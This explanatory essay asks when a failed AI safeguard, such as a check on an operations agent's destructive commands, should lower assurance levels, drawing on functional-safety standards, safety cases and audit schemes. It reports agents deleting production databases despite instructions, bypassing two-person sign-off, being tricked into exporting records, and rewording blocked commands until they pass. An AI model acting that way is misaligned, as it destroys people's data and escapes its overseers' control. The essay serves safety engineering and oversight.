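# When a failed safeguard should downgrade an AI system's assurance level

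## Safeguards, integrity levels and safety cases

An assurance level grades how far people can rely on a system or on a safeguard around it. Engineers have long graded the protective systems of chemical plants and machinery this way, and developers and regulators of AI now use comparable grades. A safeguard here means any control meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system, such as a filter on its outputs, a monitor that watches it work, or an isolated environment for testing it. When a safeguard fails in use, someone has to decide whether the grade is still justified.

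Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands itself, run its computer operations. The agent restarts servers, moves files and clears disk space. Some of its commands are destructive, meaning they delete, overwrite or shut down something. Every destructive command must pass an automatic check before it runs. Most are routine and harmless, but the check is there to block the few dangerous ones, such as an order to erase the only copy of a customer database.

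The developer claims that the check fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous commands. As evidence, it cites a test in which the check blocked all 4,602 dangerous commands. The company accepts the claim and deploys the agent. In service, the check lets through the 1,398th dangerous command.

The failure raises two separate questions, whether the claimed failure rate still holds and what the agent should be allowed to do. The claim may not need to change, because it allowed for some failures, and one failure in 6,000 dangerous commands, across test and service, is still below 1 in 1,000. But it may also be right to withdraw the agent's powers that same afternoon, since nobody yet knows why the check failed and the same command may come again tomorrow.

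The company in the example controls what the agent may do through three permission tiers. An agent that *acts alone* runs any command that passes the check. An agent that *acts with approval* needs a person's consent before each destructive command. An agent that *advises only* proposes commands, and a person runs them. Before the failure, the company let the agent act alone because it trusted the check. A downgrade lowers or suspends an assurance level, or the permission that depends on it.

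### Safety functions and demands

The most developed vocabulary for grading safeguards comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's basic standard for functional safety. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report, reproduces the standard's main definitions. A safety function is what a protective system does to put or keep the equipment it guards in a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. In a chemical plant, the event might be a burst reactor, and the function might be to open a relief valve when the temperature gets too high. For the operations agent, the equipment is the company's servers and data, the hazardous event is the execution of a dangerous command, and the safety function is to block that command.

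A demand is an occasion on which the safety function is needed. For the check, only dangerous commands count as demands, and any reliability figure depends on this distinction. If the check inspects 5,000 commands a day and ten of them are dangerous, there are ten demands a day. Passing the 4,990 harmless commands provides no evidence about whether the check can stop the ten dangerous ones.

The vocabulary fits an operations agent a little loosely. The standard is mainly about injury to people and damage to the environment. But its definition of harm includes damage to property, and the draft scope of the next edition, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, allows people to use it for protecting equipment or products where a failure would be costly. (BSI is the British national standards body.)

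It is also easy to define the safeguard too narrowly. HSE, the British safety regulator, counts everything the safety function needs, including utilities, as part of the safety-related system. For the command check, this means the server it runs on and the software that passes it each command are also part of the system. If that software skips the check and a dangerous command runs, the safety function has failed, even though the checking program did not malfunction.

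### Two scales for one level

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, the least strict, to SIL 4. Each level sets a limit on failure, measured in a unit that depends on how often the function is called on. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), a guide from a testing company, describes three modes. In low-demand mode, the function is called on at most once a year. In high-demand mode, it is called on more often. In continuous mode, it keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation.

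For low-demand use, the measure is the average probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the function fails on a randomly chosen demand. For high-demand and continuous use, it is the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, as Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation* explains. The table gives the ceilings from Ladkin (2015), *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*. Its last column converts the hourly ceiling into the pfd the command check would need if it received ten dangerous commands a day.

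| Level | Low demand: pfd below | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour below | Command check at ten demands a day: pfd below about |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 420,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 4.2 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 42 million |

The check has to be rated on the hourly scale, because it faces ten dangerous commands a day, or 3,650 a year, and low-demand mode covers no more than one a year. The developer's claim of a pfd below 1 in 1,000 matches the ceiling for SIL 3 only on the low-demand scale, so it doesn't justify rating the check SIL 3.

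In 10,000 hours, or about 417 days, the check receives some 4,170 dangerous commands. If it fails on 1 in 1,000, its claimed limit, it lets about 4 through. SIL 1, the standard's lowest level, requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or 0.1 in 10,000 hours. The check therefore misses SIL 1 by a factor of about 40.

Both scales are valid. The owner of a system cares how often harm occurs, which is the demand rate multiplied by the pfd if nothing else prevents it. A pfd of 1 in 1,000 means an average of one failure in a thousand years at one demand a year, but one every hundred days at ten demands a day. The command check failed on about its 140th day of service, which is unsurprising for a check that only just meets its claimed pfd. A company that expected years without a failure had misread the claim.

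*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives a rule of thumb for testing: 99% confidence in a given pfd requires a number of failure-free demands equal to 4.6 times the inverse of that pfd. A pfd of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 4,600 demands, which is where the developer's test comes from. SIL 1 at this demand rate requires a pfd of 1 in 42,000, which takes about 190,000. A computer may well run that many test commands quickly, but it would be hard to write 190,000 dangerous commands that resemble what the agent will really send.

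The hourly figure also depends on how often the check receives dangerous commands. If the company connects a second, equally active agent, the expected failures per hour double, even though the check has not changed. If the agent improves until it issues only one dangerous command every hundred hours, a pfd of 1 in 1,000 just reaches the SIL 1 ceiling. A level stated for the check alone, without a demand rate, omits one of the two factors that determine the risk.

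### Random and systematic failure

The arithmetic so far treats the check as if it were subject to random hardware failure, like a relay. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will wear out, but engineers can measure the failure rate of a large batch of identical relays. A systematic failure has a fixed cause in the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation, and it goes away only when somebody changes one of these.

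Software does not wear out, and IEC 61508 classes its failures as systematic. If the command check has no rule for one particular way of deleting a backup, it will miss that command every time. These failures still have a probability because nobody can predict which commands the agent will send. The pfd of a piece of software measures how often demands hit one of its faults, so it depends on the operational profile, the mix of demands that the system meets in use. If that mix changes, the pfd can change even if the program does not. The failures of a check built on a language model look somewhat less systematic, because the same model may block a command on one try and pass it on the next. But the underlying weakness still has a cause in training or design, and running the check again does not remove it.

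The standard treats hardware and software differently for this reason. Ladkin points out that its numerical ceilings apply to whole safety functions and concern random failures, and that it sets no such explicit figure for software. People analyse the hazards and assign a SIL to the safety function. The software that carries out part of that function inherits the SIL, and the developers then apply the methods that the standard recommends for that level.

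This earns them a systematic capability grade, from SC 1 to SC 4, which expresses confidence that an element's design and development prevent systematic failures well enough for the corresponding SIL. In the draft of the next edition's software part, which BSI released for comment, the required techniques are "graded against the required systematic capability". The current list includes formal methods, coding standards, static analysis, and traceability from each safety requirement to the design and the tests. Probabilistic testing, the kind of evidence the command check's developer offers, is one of many techniques on the list.

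Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that the standard does not require anyone to show that the software meets a reliability target. The safety function has to meet such a target and the software is part of the function, so the software must have a target of its own. They know of very few cases in which a developer has adequately shown assessors that the software meets its target, and they think doing so should be routine.

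Their own figures also suggest why the standard relies on development methods instead. Showing by observation alone that a continuously running function meets SIL 4, at 99% confidence, takes 460 million hours without a failure, or more than 50,000 years for a single copy. At that level, assessors have little choice but to trust how the system was built. Ladkin and Littlewood's complaint has real force for the command check's claim, because testing a few thousand demands is feasible and a good development process is no reason to skip it.

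The difference in basis matters a lot for a downgrade. If a SIL rests on prescribed methods, one failure in service shows that the methods left a fault in the software, but it does not refute any figure, because nobody had to give one. The claim about the command check rests on a figure and a test. That is more than many certified programs have, but it still does not qualify for a SIL under IEC 61508.

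### AI components under IEC 61508

As of early December 2026, the standard's second edition (2010) is still in force. Voting on the final text of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association, whose members help to revise the standard, expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page.

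The 2010 edition has very little on AI. Its table of software architecture techniques has one entry that names AI, for fault correction, and the standard's committees are reviewing that entry. TR 5469 states that mature functional safety standards do not cover the use of AI, and that some forbid it.

TR 5469 imposes no requirements but offers a way of sorting AI components into three classes. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical national edition, sets out the scheme in full. Class I covers AI that people can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II covers AI for which those standards do not suffice, but developers can find additional methods that reduce the risk enough. Class III covers AI for which no such methods were known when TR 5469 came out. One system can contain components from several classes. For example,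 the code libraries under a neural network may belong to Class I, while the deep learning model more likely belongs to Class II or III.

A separate scale, the usage level, records what the AI does, and it puts the command check and the agent at different levels. If the check is a language model that decides whether to block a command, it falls under level A1, which covers AI that makes automated decisions within a safety-related system. The agent is not part of the safety function, but it sends the dangerous commands, so it matches the example given for level C, an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. At levels A1 to C, where the AI can affect the safety function, the classification allows only models that finish learning before they go into service. A check that kept learning from live commands would drift from the version that passed the tests.

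The third edition will do little to change this. Its published summary limits the AI requirements to the analysis of hazards and risks, with references to outside guidance. In the draft scope that BSI circulated, the standard applies to Class I algorithms directly and to Class II algorithms only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a new specification. The draft makes no provision for Class III algorithms, though people may still apply SILs to the hardware that runs them. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, describes the first part of TS 22440 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The specification is unfinished, and Part 3, which contains the worked examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026.

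The answer for the operations agent depends on how the developer built the check. Hand-written rules are ordinary software, so a developer can in principle take them through IEC 61508 even though they restrain an AI. A language model used as the check has no settled route to a SIL. No table shows which SIL a command check should have, because the standard leaves that choice to the people responsible for each application, as Omron notes. Anyone who calls an AI safeguard "SIL 2" should state a demand rate, a development process and a reason why the standard applies at all.

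### The safety case

The company has no SIL to look up, so it needs another way to record what it believes about the agent and why. The usual way is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. TR 5469 similarly suggests using an assurance case, the more general form of such an argument, to show that an AI system meets its acceptance criteria. A real safety case may run to hundreds of pages, but a simplified one for the operations agent needs only four boxes.

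| Box | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The agent is acceptably safe when it acts alone on the company's servers. |
| Claim about the check | The check fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous commands. |
| Evidence | In a test with 4,602 dangerous commands, the check blocked all of them. |
| Assumptions | Dangerous commands in service are of the same kinds as in the test, in the same proportions. Earlier commands do not affect how the check handles the next one. Somebody notices every failure. Dangerous commands arrive at about ten a day. The company can recover from the occasional one that gets through. |

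The evidence supports the claim about the check, and that claim supports the top claim, but only while the assumptions hold. The last assumption matters because the claim about the check allows for a failure every hundred days. The agent is therefore acceptably safe only if the company can tolerate that failure rate, for instance because it keeps backups that the agent cannot reach. If it has no such backups, the top claim was unsupported from the first day, regardless of how the check performed later.

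Developers leave the statistical assumptions unwritten most often. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that a safety case that uses such figures must document why the conditions behind them hold. One condition is that every failure is detected. The company counts the command that got through as number 1,398 because it knows of 1,397 blocked ones before it. If an earlier dangerous command also got through unnoticed, both the count and the failure rate are wrong.

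An honest developer can also be mistaken about an assumption. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a moderately critical program whose developer had deliberately tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured the assessors that there was none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

The failed command doesn't change the evidence in the safety case, because the check did block 4,602 test commands. It may give reason to doubt that the test resembled service, that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000, or that the agent is safe to act alone. Safety engineers call such a reason for doubt a defeater, and the company can accept one of these doubts without accepting the others. The permission tier depends on the top claim, which is about an agent that acts alone. If the company moves the agent to the tier where a person approves its actions before they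 reach the servers, the company needs a different safety case that relies less on the check and much more on the person.

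## What is lowered when a level is lowered

After the failure, someone at the company proposes to lower the command check's level. "Level" could mean four things: how dependable the check needs to be, how dependable it is, how sure an assessor can be of that, or what the company lets the agent do because of it. A failure can change any one without changing the others.

Engineers use safety integrity levels to describe both how dependable a system must be and how dependable it is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe assessors' confidence. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes five autonomy tiers to describe permissions, from T0 for an agent that only reads or suggests to T4 for one that acts without real-time approval.

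| Meaning | Definition | Existing scale | Command check before the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required integrity | The highest failure rate that a particular use can tolerate, given how often demands arrive and how much harm a failure does | The SIL that engineers assign to a safety function | One failure in a hundred days, which means a pfd below 1 in 1,000 at ten demands a day |
| Achieved integrity | The failure rate that the safeguard really has under the demands of that use | The same SIL ceilings, applied to the finished system | Unknown, but the developer claims a pfd below 1 in 1,000 |
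| Assessor's confidence | How strongly the evidence supports a finding about the safeguard, whether the finding is good or bad | AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4 | 99%, from one test, if the assumptions behind it hold |
| Permission | What the system may do without a person's approval | Autonomy tiers, T0 to T4 | Acts alone, roughly T4 |

The company should let the agent act alone only if it is confident enough that the achieved integrity meets the required integrity. Before downgrading anything, it needs to work out which part of that condition no longer holds. A record that reads only "SIL 2" makes this harder, because it may describe a requirement or a result. A rise in the required SIL makes the condition harder to meet, while a rise in the achieved SIL makes it easier.

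### How sure an assessor can be

Brundage and colleagues designed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for independent audits of companies that build frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best. An AAL grades how much confidence other people can place in an audit's conclusions. It rises as the auditors get more time and access and rely less on the company's own statements.

| Level | What the audit requires | What it can still miss | Status in January 2026 |
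|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months on one system; use of several versions from outside, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Feasible, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the inside of key systems; safety cases, logs and incident records; auditors repeat some of the company's tests | Problems in areas that nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud | Near-term goal for the most advanced companies, achievable by mid-2026 with investment |
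| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; authority to examine anything; continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Not yet feasible, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification by several independent teams, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that no expert has thought of | Not yet feasible, possibly late 2027 |

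Brundage and colleagues estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, and audits for higher levels cost several million dollars a year.

An AAL grades confidence in a finding, whether the finding is good or bad. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. So a failure can lower the estimate of achieved integrity while raising confidence in that estimate. If engineers replay the failed command fifty times and the check lets it through every time, they know more about the check than they did before the incident.

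The level of the earlier audit also affects how far the doubt should spread. The scheme is meant for AI developers, but the same reasoning applies to the command check. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. If nobody outside the developer saw the test with 4,602 commands, the failure is some reason to ask whether the test took place as described. An AAL-2 auditor would have repeated a sample of the test, so the more likely explanation is that the test commands did not resemble the ones in service.

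Hsu and colleagues grade evidence on a simpler scale. At Level 1, an institution compiles its own documents and settings. At Level 2, it also tests the agent, and at Level 3, an independent assessor runs the tests. Each of four parts of the claim gets its own grade: the agent's autonomy, its field of work, its permitted actions and the controls around it. The headline level is the lowest of the four. If a failure discredits the tests of the controls and leaves only documents, the headline level drops to 1, even if independent tests still support the other three parts.

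Confidence can also lapse altogether. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list the assumptions they depend on, and to expire automatically when a key assumption stops holding. Once an AAL-2 finding expires, nobody should rely on it, even at AAL-1, until someone has checked it again.

### A scale on which higher means more dangerous

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, the policy defined levels of model capability and the protections each required. It called these protections AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. At first the term also covered models, so both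 a model and its safeguards could be "ASL-3".

A higher ASL therefore marked a more dangerous model that needed more protection. Suppose a filter that should stop people from getting help with biological weapons fails on an ASL-3 model. "Downgrading" the model to ASL-2 in response would mean declaring it less dangerous and relaxing its safeguards just after one of them failed. The requirement has to stay at ASL-3. The failure raises doubt about whether the protections still meet that requirement, and if they do not, the company has to repair them or restrict the model.

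In October 2024, Anthropic narrowed "ASL" to mean groups of safeguards and introduced separate capability thresholds for models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, ASLs describe only the protections it maintains for existing models. Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future capabilities, so it now sets out thresholds and recommends that any developer who crosses one make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It does not promise to follow these recommendations unilaterally, and lists its own plans separately.

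So the label has moved from required integrity to something closer to achieved integrity. It still mostly refers to measures, such as access controls, bug bounties and filters, rather than a failure rate. One of the few performance conditions is that the filters must be at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic built for ASL-3. If a failure shows they are weaker, it is honest to record that the protections no longer amount to ASL-3, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model needs less protection.

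The requirement can also rise when no safeguard has failed. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 10 November 2026, the company stated in an amended prospectus that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based the decision on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Under its policy, Anthropic plans extra protections for this threshold, including ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of critical AI development work. Existing safeguards may have worked as well as they had the week before, but Anthropic now needed more from them.

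### Three hard cases

Suppose an auditor had warned the company before deployment that the check misses one kind of dangerous command. The agent can shorten a backup's retention period, and the storage system then deletes the backup a day later. The company deployed the agent anyway, and the 1,398th dangerous command was of this kind. None of the three levels should fall, because the check is as good as the auditor reported, the use has the same requirements as before, and the auditor has become more credible.

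Whether the agent should keep its permission to act alone depends on how the company responded to the warning. If the company accepted the gap because it keeps other copies, and the copies worked, the agent can keep the permission. If the company ignored the warning, it never had good reason to grant the permission and should withdraw it. The estimate of achieved integrity must still fall if the auditor predicted the fault but underestimated the probability of failure on demand, for example by expecting such a command once a year when the agent sends three a week.

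Demands can also turn out more frequent than the safety case assumed. Suppose the agent received an update on the morning of the failure and now issues a hundred dangerous commands a day instead of ten, in the same mix as before. The check still fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000, but that now allows up to one failure every ten days. The company can tolerate only one every hundred days, so the required pfd is now 1 in 10,000. By Ladkin and Littlewood's rule of thumb, showing this takes about 46,000 commands without a failure, ten times the size of the developer's test.

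If the company lowered the check's rating here, it would blame a component that has not changed and mislead anyone who uses the same check where dangerous commands are rare. The permission has to change unless the company can undo the update or strengthen the check.

This diagnosis is safe only if the extra commands are new. If the agent has issued a hundred a day all along, it has issued about 14,000 in 140 days, and the company has to find out what happened to the roughly 12,600 it never counted. If the check blocked them, its record is better than anyone thought, but if they ran unnoticed, the check has missed about nine in ten dangerous commands.

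The check can also work as specified and still let harm through. Suppose the specification defines a dangerous command as one that deletes or overwrites a customer database or its backups. The agent deletes an encryption key instead. The files are all still there, but nobody can read them. The developer wrote the 4,602 test commands from the same specification, so they included no command of this kind.

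The check's achieved integrity against its specification has not changed, but nobody ever established its integrity against the loss of customer data, which is what the company cares about. The company now needs a broader safety function that also stops commands that make data unreadable, and it has no figure for that function. Re-rating the check from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 would understate its reliability on deletions, which it handles well, and greatly overstate its reliability on commands involving keys, which it never blocks.

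An assessor who correctly confirmed that the check met its specification may still have misled the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which someone examines one part correctly but treats the result as if it settled the overall risk.

### One step down, or no claim

Even a level one step lower is a new claim that needs its own evidence. Someone who re-rates the check to 1 in 100 is claiming that it fails on fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous commands. One failure in 6,000 easily supports that claim if future commands resemble past ones, but an unexplained failure puts that in doubt. If the check always misses one kind of command, its pfd is at least as high as that kind's share of all dangerous commands. If the agent starts a project where that share is 1 in 20, the pfd is at least 1 in 20, five times the claimed limit of 1 in 100.

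Lowering an assurance level by one step is right when the failure did not affect the support for the lower level. Anthropic took a step down in September 2026, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. It changed its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It still released the model, so the higher risk assessment did not change whether release was permitted. Uncertainty alone can't show that one step is enough. That takes an argument that the risk is low even if the incidents are as bad as they might be.

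Hsu and colleagues offer an alternative to lowering the level. Their agent reliability profile records only the claim that one deployed agent works reliably at a stated autonomy tier, in a stated field, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. Separately from the five tiers, they define a status called U, for unprofiled, which means that no reliability claim is available. U is not a tier below T0, the most restricted way for an agent to work. An institution that finds an agent in this status must fix the problem, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

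Strictly, U is for agents whose controls, fallback or limits on action are unspecified, which does not quite describe the command check. The example of a bank's payment agent is closer. When the vendor ships a new version of the underlying model, the bank suspends the profile until it has tested the agent again. The old tests no longer describe the agent in service, even though nobody has shown that the new version is worse. Likewise, the company should not rely on the command check's claimed pfd while the failure is unexplained, although the claim may turn out to be true.

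A low grade would also confuse missing evidence with bad results. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) graded 30 public agent projects on a scale from 0 to 7, using only code and documentation. Eighteen projects received a level, all of them 1 or 2. The other twelve stayed "undetermined" because the language-model judges had not seen the files they needed. The paper reports a range of possible levels for such cases. A range could suit the command check too, if its pessimistic end allows for the worst mix of commands the agent might plausibly send.

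The effect of a failure also depends on how the claim is worded. A claim that failures occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases can still hold after one failure, but a claim that they never occur cannot. Some institutions build many agents on one shared platform, and Hsu and colleagues want the platform to carry a claim that no agent on it can exceed a set degree of autonomy. A single counterexample refutes that claim and voids the profiles of all the agents that depend on it, including those that stayed within the limit.

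Suspending claims can be criticized as too blunt, because a company that loses a rating after every unexplained failure has a reason to stop reporting failures, and its operations team still needs to know what the agent may do tonight. The agent must have some set of powers at every moment, but a claim can be absent for a week. The company can therefore suspend its claim about the check and, on the same afternoon, give the agent a definite set of powers that does not depend on the check.

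The next tier down may not provide that. If the check inspects 5,000 destructive commands a day and one person has to approve them all in an eight-hour shift, each command gets less than six seconds. Hsu and colleagues would not count this as T2, the tier at which a person approves every material action. They classify the agent as T3 if logs show that people approve its actions by reflex. A T3 agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. Moving the agent to "advises only" does not help either if the same person then has to run 5,000 suggested commands. The company would do better to remove destructive commands from the agent's permitted actions for a few days. The agent would get less done, but its safety would not depend on the check or on a tired reviewer.

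## Which events count as a failure of the safeguard

Taking destructive commands away from the agent gives the company a few days to decide whether the check failed. The 1,398th dangerous command was clearly a failure, because the check received it and let it run. Other events are harder to classify, such as when an engineer had switched the check off for maintenance, or when a backup undid the damage before any customer noticed. Counting too few events as failures leaves the company trusting a check that does not work, while counting too many leads it to repair the check when someone else made the mistake.

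An event counts as a failure of the safeguard if a real situation required the safeguard to act, the situation fell within the conditions the developer's claim covers, and the safeguard did not do what the developer claimed. An event that doesn't meet all three criteria may still be serious, but it counts against a different claim.

### Demands, conditions and claims

A real demand on the check is a dangerous command that the agent issues in service. Commands that testers send, or that engineers replay after an incident, belong in the test record. The company decides whether a command was dangerous by asking what would have happened if nothing had stopped it. An order to erase the only copy of a database is dangerous even if the company later learns that nobody needed the data. Otherwise, people could remove almost any failure from the record by pointing out that things turned out well.

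Unlike an overheating reactor, an agent can also reword a blocked command and try again. If the sixth version gets through, the company can record one failure in six commands or one failure in one attempt. At a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000, an agent that tries 700 versions has about an even chance of getting one through, if the tries are independent. Customers care about the rate per attempt, because they can lose a database if any version gets through. The developer therefore has to state whether its claimed pfd applies to single commands or whole attempts.

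A limit that nobody wrote down beforehand should not excuse a failure, though people are tempted to narrow the safeguard's conditions afterwards. Suppose an agent writes a script that deletes a backup, and the developer replies that the check only ever read single commands. If the developer had promised a check on every destructive command, the event counts as a failure. If the developer had stated the limit before deployment, the claimed probability of failure on demand (pfd) stands, but the safety case doesn't cover scripts, so the company still has no good reason to let the agent act alone.

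Whether an event counts as a failure depends on exactly what the safeguard was claimed to do. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, describes a financial firm whose agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone tricked it with a routine-looking request. The firm logged the export only after the data had left. This would count as a failure if the firm had claimed to prevent improper exports, but as a success if it had claimed only to keep a record of exports.

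### Borderline events

| Event | Does it count against the check's pfd? | Which other claim does it count against? |
|---|---|---|
| The check blocks a harmless command | No | Routine work can proceed |
| The check passes a dangerous command, but another layer prevents the harm | Yes | None, and the other layer gets credit for a success |
| The agent sends a dangerous command outside the stated conditions | No | The test conditions match those in service |
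| A person deliberately goes around the check | No | Only the right people can override the check, and they do so for good reasons |
| The agent goes around the check | No, if the pfd covers only commands that reach the check | Every destructive command passes through the check |
| Someone has switched the check off or set it up wrongly | Only if the pfd describes the check as installed | The company keeps the check working |
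| Nobody notices a wrong pass at the time | Yes, from the date it happened | Somebody notices every failure |

Engineers call a wrong block a safe failure and a wrong pass a dangerous failure. If the check blocks 50 of the 4,990 harmless commands it sees each day, its pfd does not change, because harmless commands are not demands. The company should still investigate these blocks, because one fault can cause both kinds of error. Wang and colleagues describe an example from Lovable, an AI tool for building websites. Its agent wrote an access check with the logic reversed, which locked out legitimate users and let strangers in. A complaint from a locked-out user was therefore also evidence of a dangerous failure. More than 170 applications went live with this flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

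Wrongly blocking a command can also cause harm. If the agent tries to shut down a server that is leaking customer data and the check blocks the command, the leak continues. This counts against the top claim that the agent is acceptably safe, but not against a claim about dangerous commands.

When a person bypasses the check, the check itself has usually not failed. If an engineer with administrator rights deletes a database directly, the command never reaches the check, so the event counts against the company's access controls. Overrides are harder to classify. If the check blocks a dangerous command and a member of staff releases it, the check worked, but the customer's data is still lost. If staff release 1 in 50 correctly blocked commands, about 1 in 50 dangerous commands will run, roughly twenty times the claimed limit of 1 in 1,000. The company therefore needs one failure rate for the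 check alone and another for the check combined with the staff who can override it.

A bypass by the agent counts as a failure because the safeguard exists to restrain the agent. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. According to Wang and colleagues, this let it bypass the two-person sign-off normally required for production changes, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Nobody asked a second person to review the change, so the event isn't evidence of how well reviewers judge changes. It still counts as a failure of the whole safety function, which was supposed to put every such change before two people.

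Some safeguards are only instructions. In July 2025, a company founder told Replit's coding agent not to change anything, and it deleted the production database anyway. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent weighs a prohibition in its instructions against its other instructions, so it can still do what the prohibition forbids. The deletion counts against the claim that the agent obeys instructions not to make changes. It could count against a separate control on deletions only if one existed.

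Misconfiguration can cause the same damage even when every component works as configured. At PocketOS, another company in the study, a coding agent used an access token issued for managing internet domains. The token's permissions also covered deleting production data, and the agent erased the production database and its volume-level backups in about nine seconds. The access control accepted a valid token, so the failure was in the claim that the token's permissions matched its purpose.

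A pfd measured in the laboratory describes the command check while it is running, but the customer needs a figure for the check as installed. If the company leaves the check off for one day in every hundred while the agent keeps working, at least 1 in 100 dangerous commands will run on average, even if the check makes no mistakes while it is on. If the company switches it off for an approved test in an isolated environment, commands in that test do not count as demands on the check, but the isolation must then hold without it.

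The company should record a failure under the date it happened, even if nobody noticed it until later. If engineers find in June that the check passed a dangerous command in March, the company should correct the March figures and review every later decision that relied on them. The discovery also contradicts the assumption that every failure is noticed, and losing that assumption can make the statistics less reliable than the added failure does.

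### Lucky escapes

People are most inclined to leave out a wrong pass that did no harm. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied this tendency experimentally in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, which defines a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Ratings for the success and the near miss were similar, and both differed significantly from ratings for the failure.

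A second set of studies tested whether near misses also change what people do next. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups information about failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. Across these studies, near-miss information led people to choose a riskier option because the danger felt smaller, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. So a company could have an accurate estimate of a safeguard's probability of failure on demand (pfd) and still become less cautious after each harmless failure.

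Later work found a similar effect in other settings. *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) reported on an experiment about buying flood insurance. Participants who had experienced a near miss perceived less risk than others, even when the information in front of them pointed to a high risk. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. People who see it as a disaster that did not happen take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions.

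Personality also affects how people interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item scale, developed with 298 online respondents, that measures whether someone tends to see near misses as signs of resilience or of vulnerability. Scores predicted how people responded to a near-miss scenario.

*Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) reports a partly contrary result. In its experiment, near-losses changed the supply of and demand for insurance when participants were uncertain about what others would do, but did not change how individuals valued the insurance on their own. The experiments therefore don't show that everyone underestimates risk after every lucky escape. Because two reasonable managers may interpret the same harmless failure in opposite ways, the experiments support deciding in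 advance which events count as failures.

A wrong pass should count against the check whether or not it causes harm. Suppose a check fails once every hundred days, and backups prevent lasting harm in nine out of ten cases. Lasting harm then occurs about once every thousand days, so a company that records only harmful failures would wait almost three years, on average, for the first entry. The failure rate it recorded would also be a tenth of the true rate, and would rise whenever somebody neglected the backups, even if the check had not changed.

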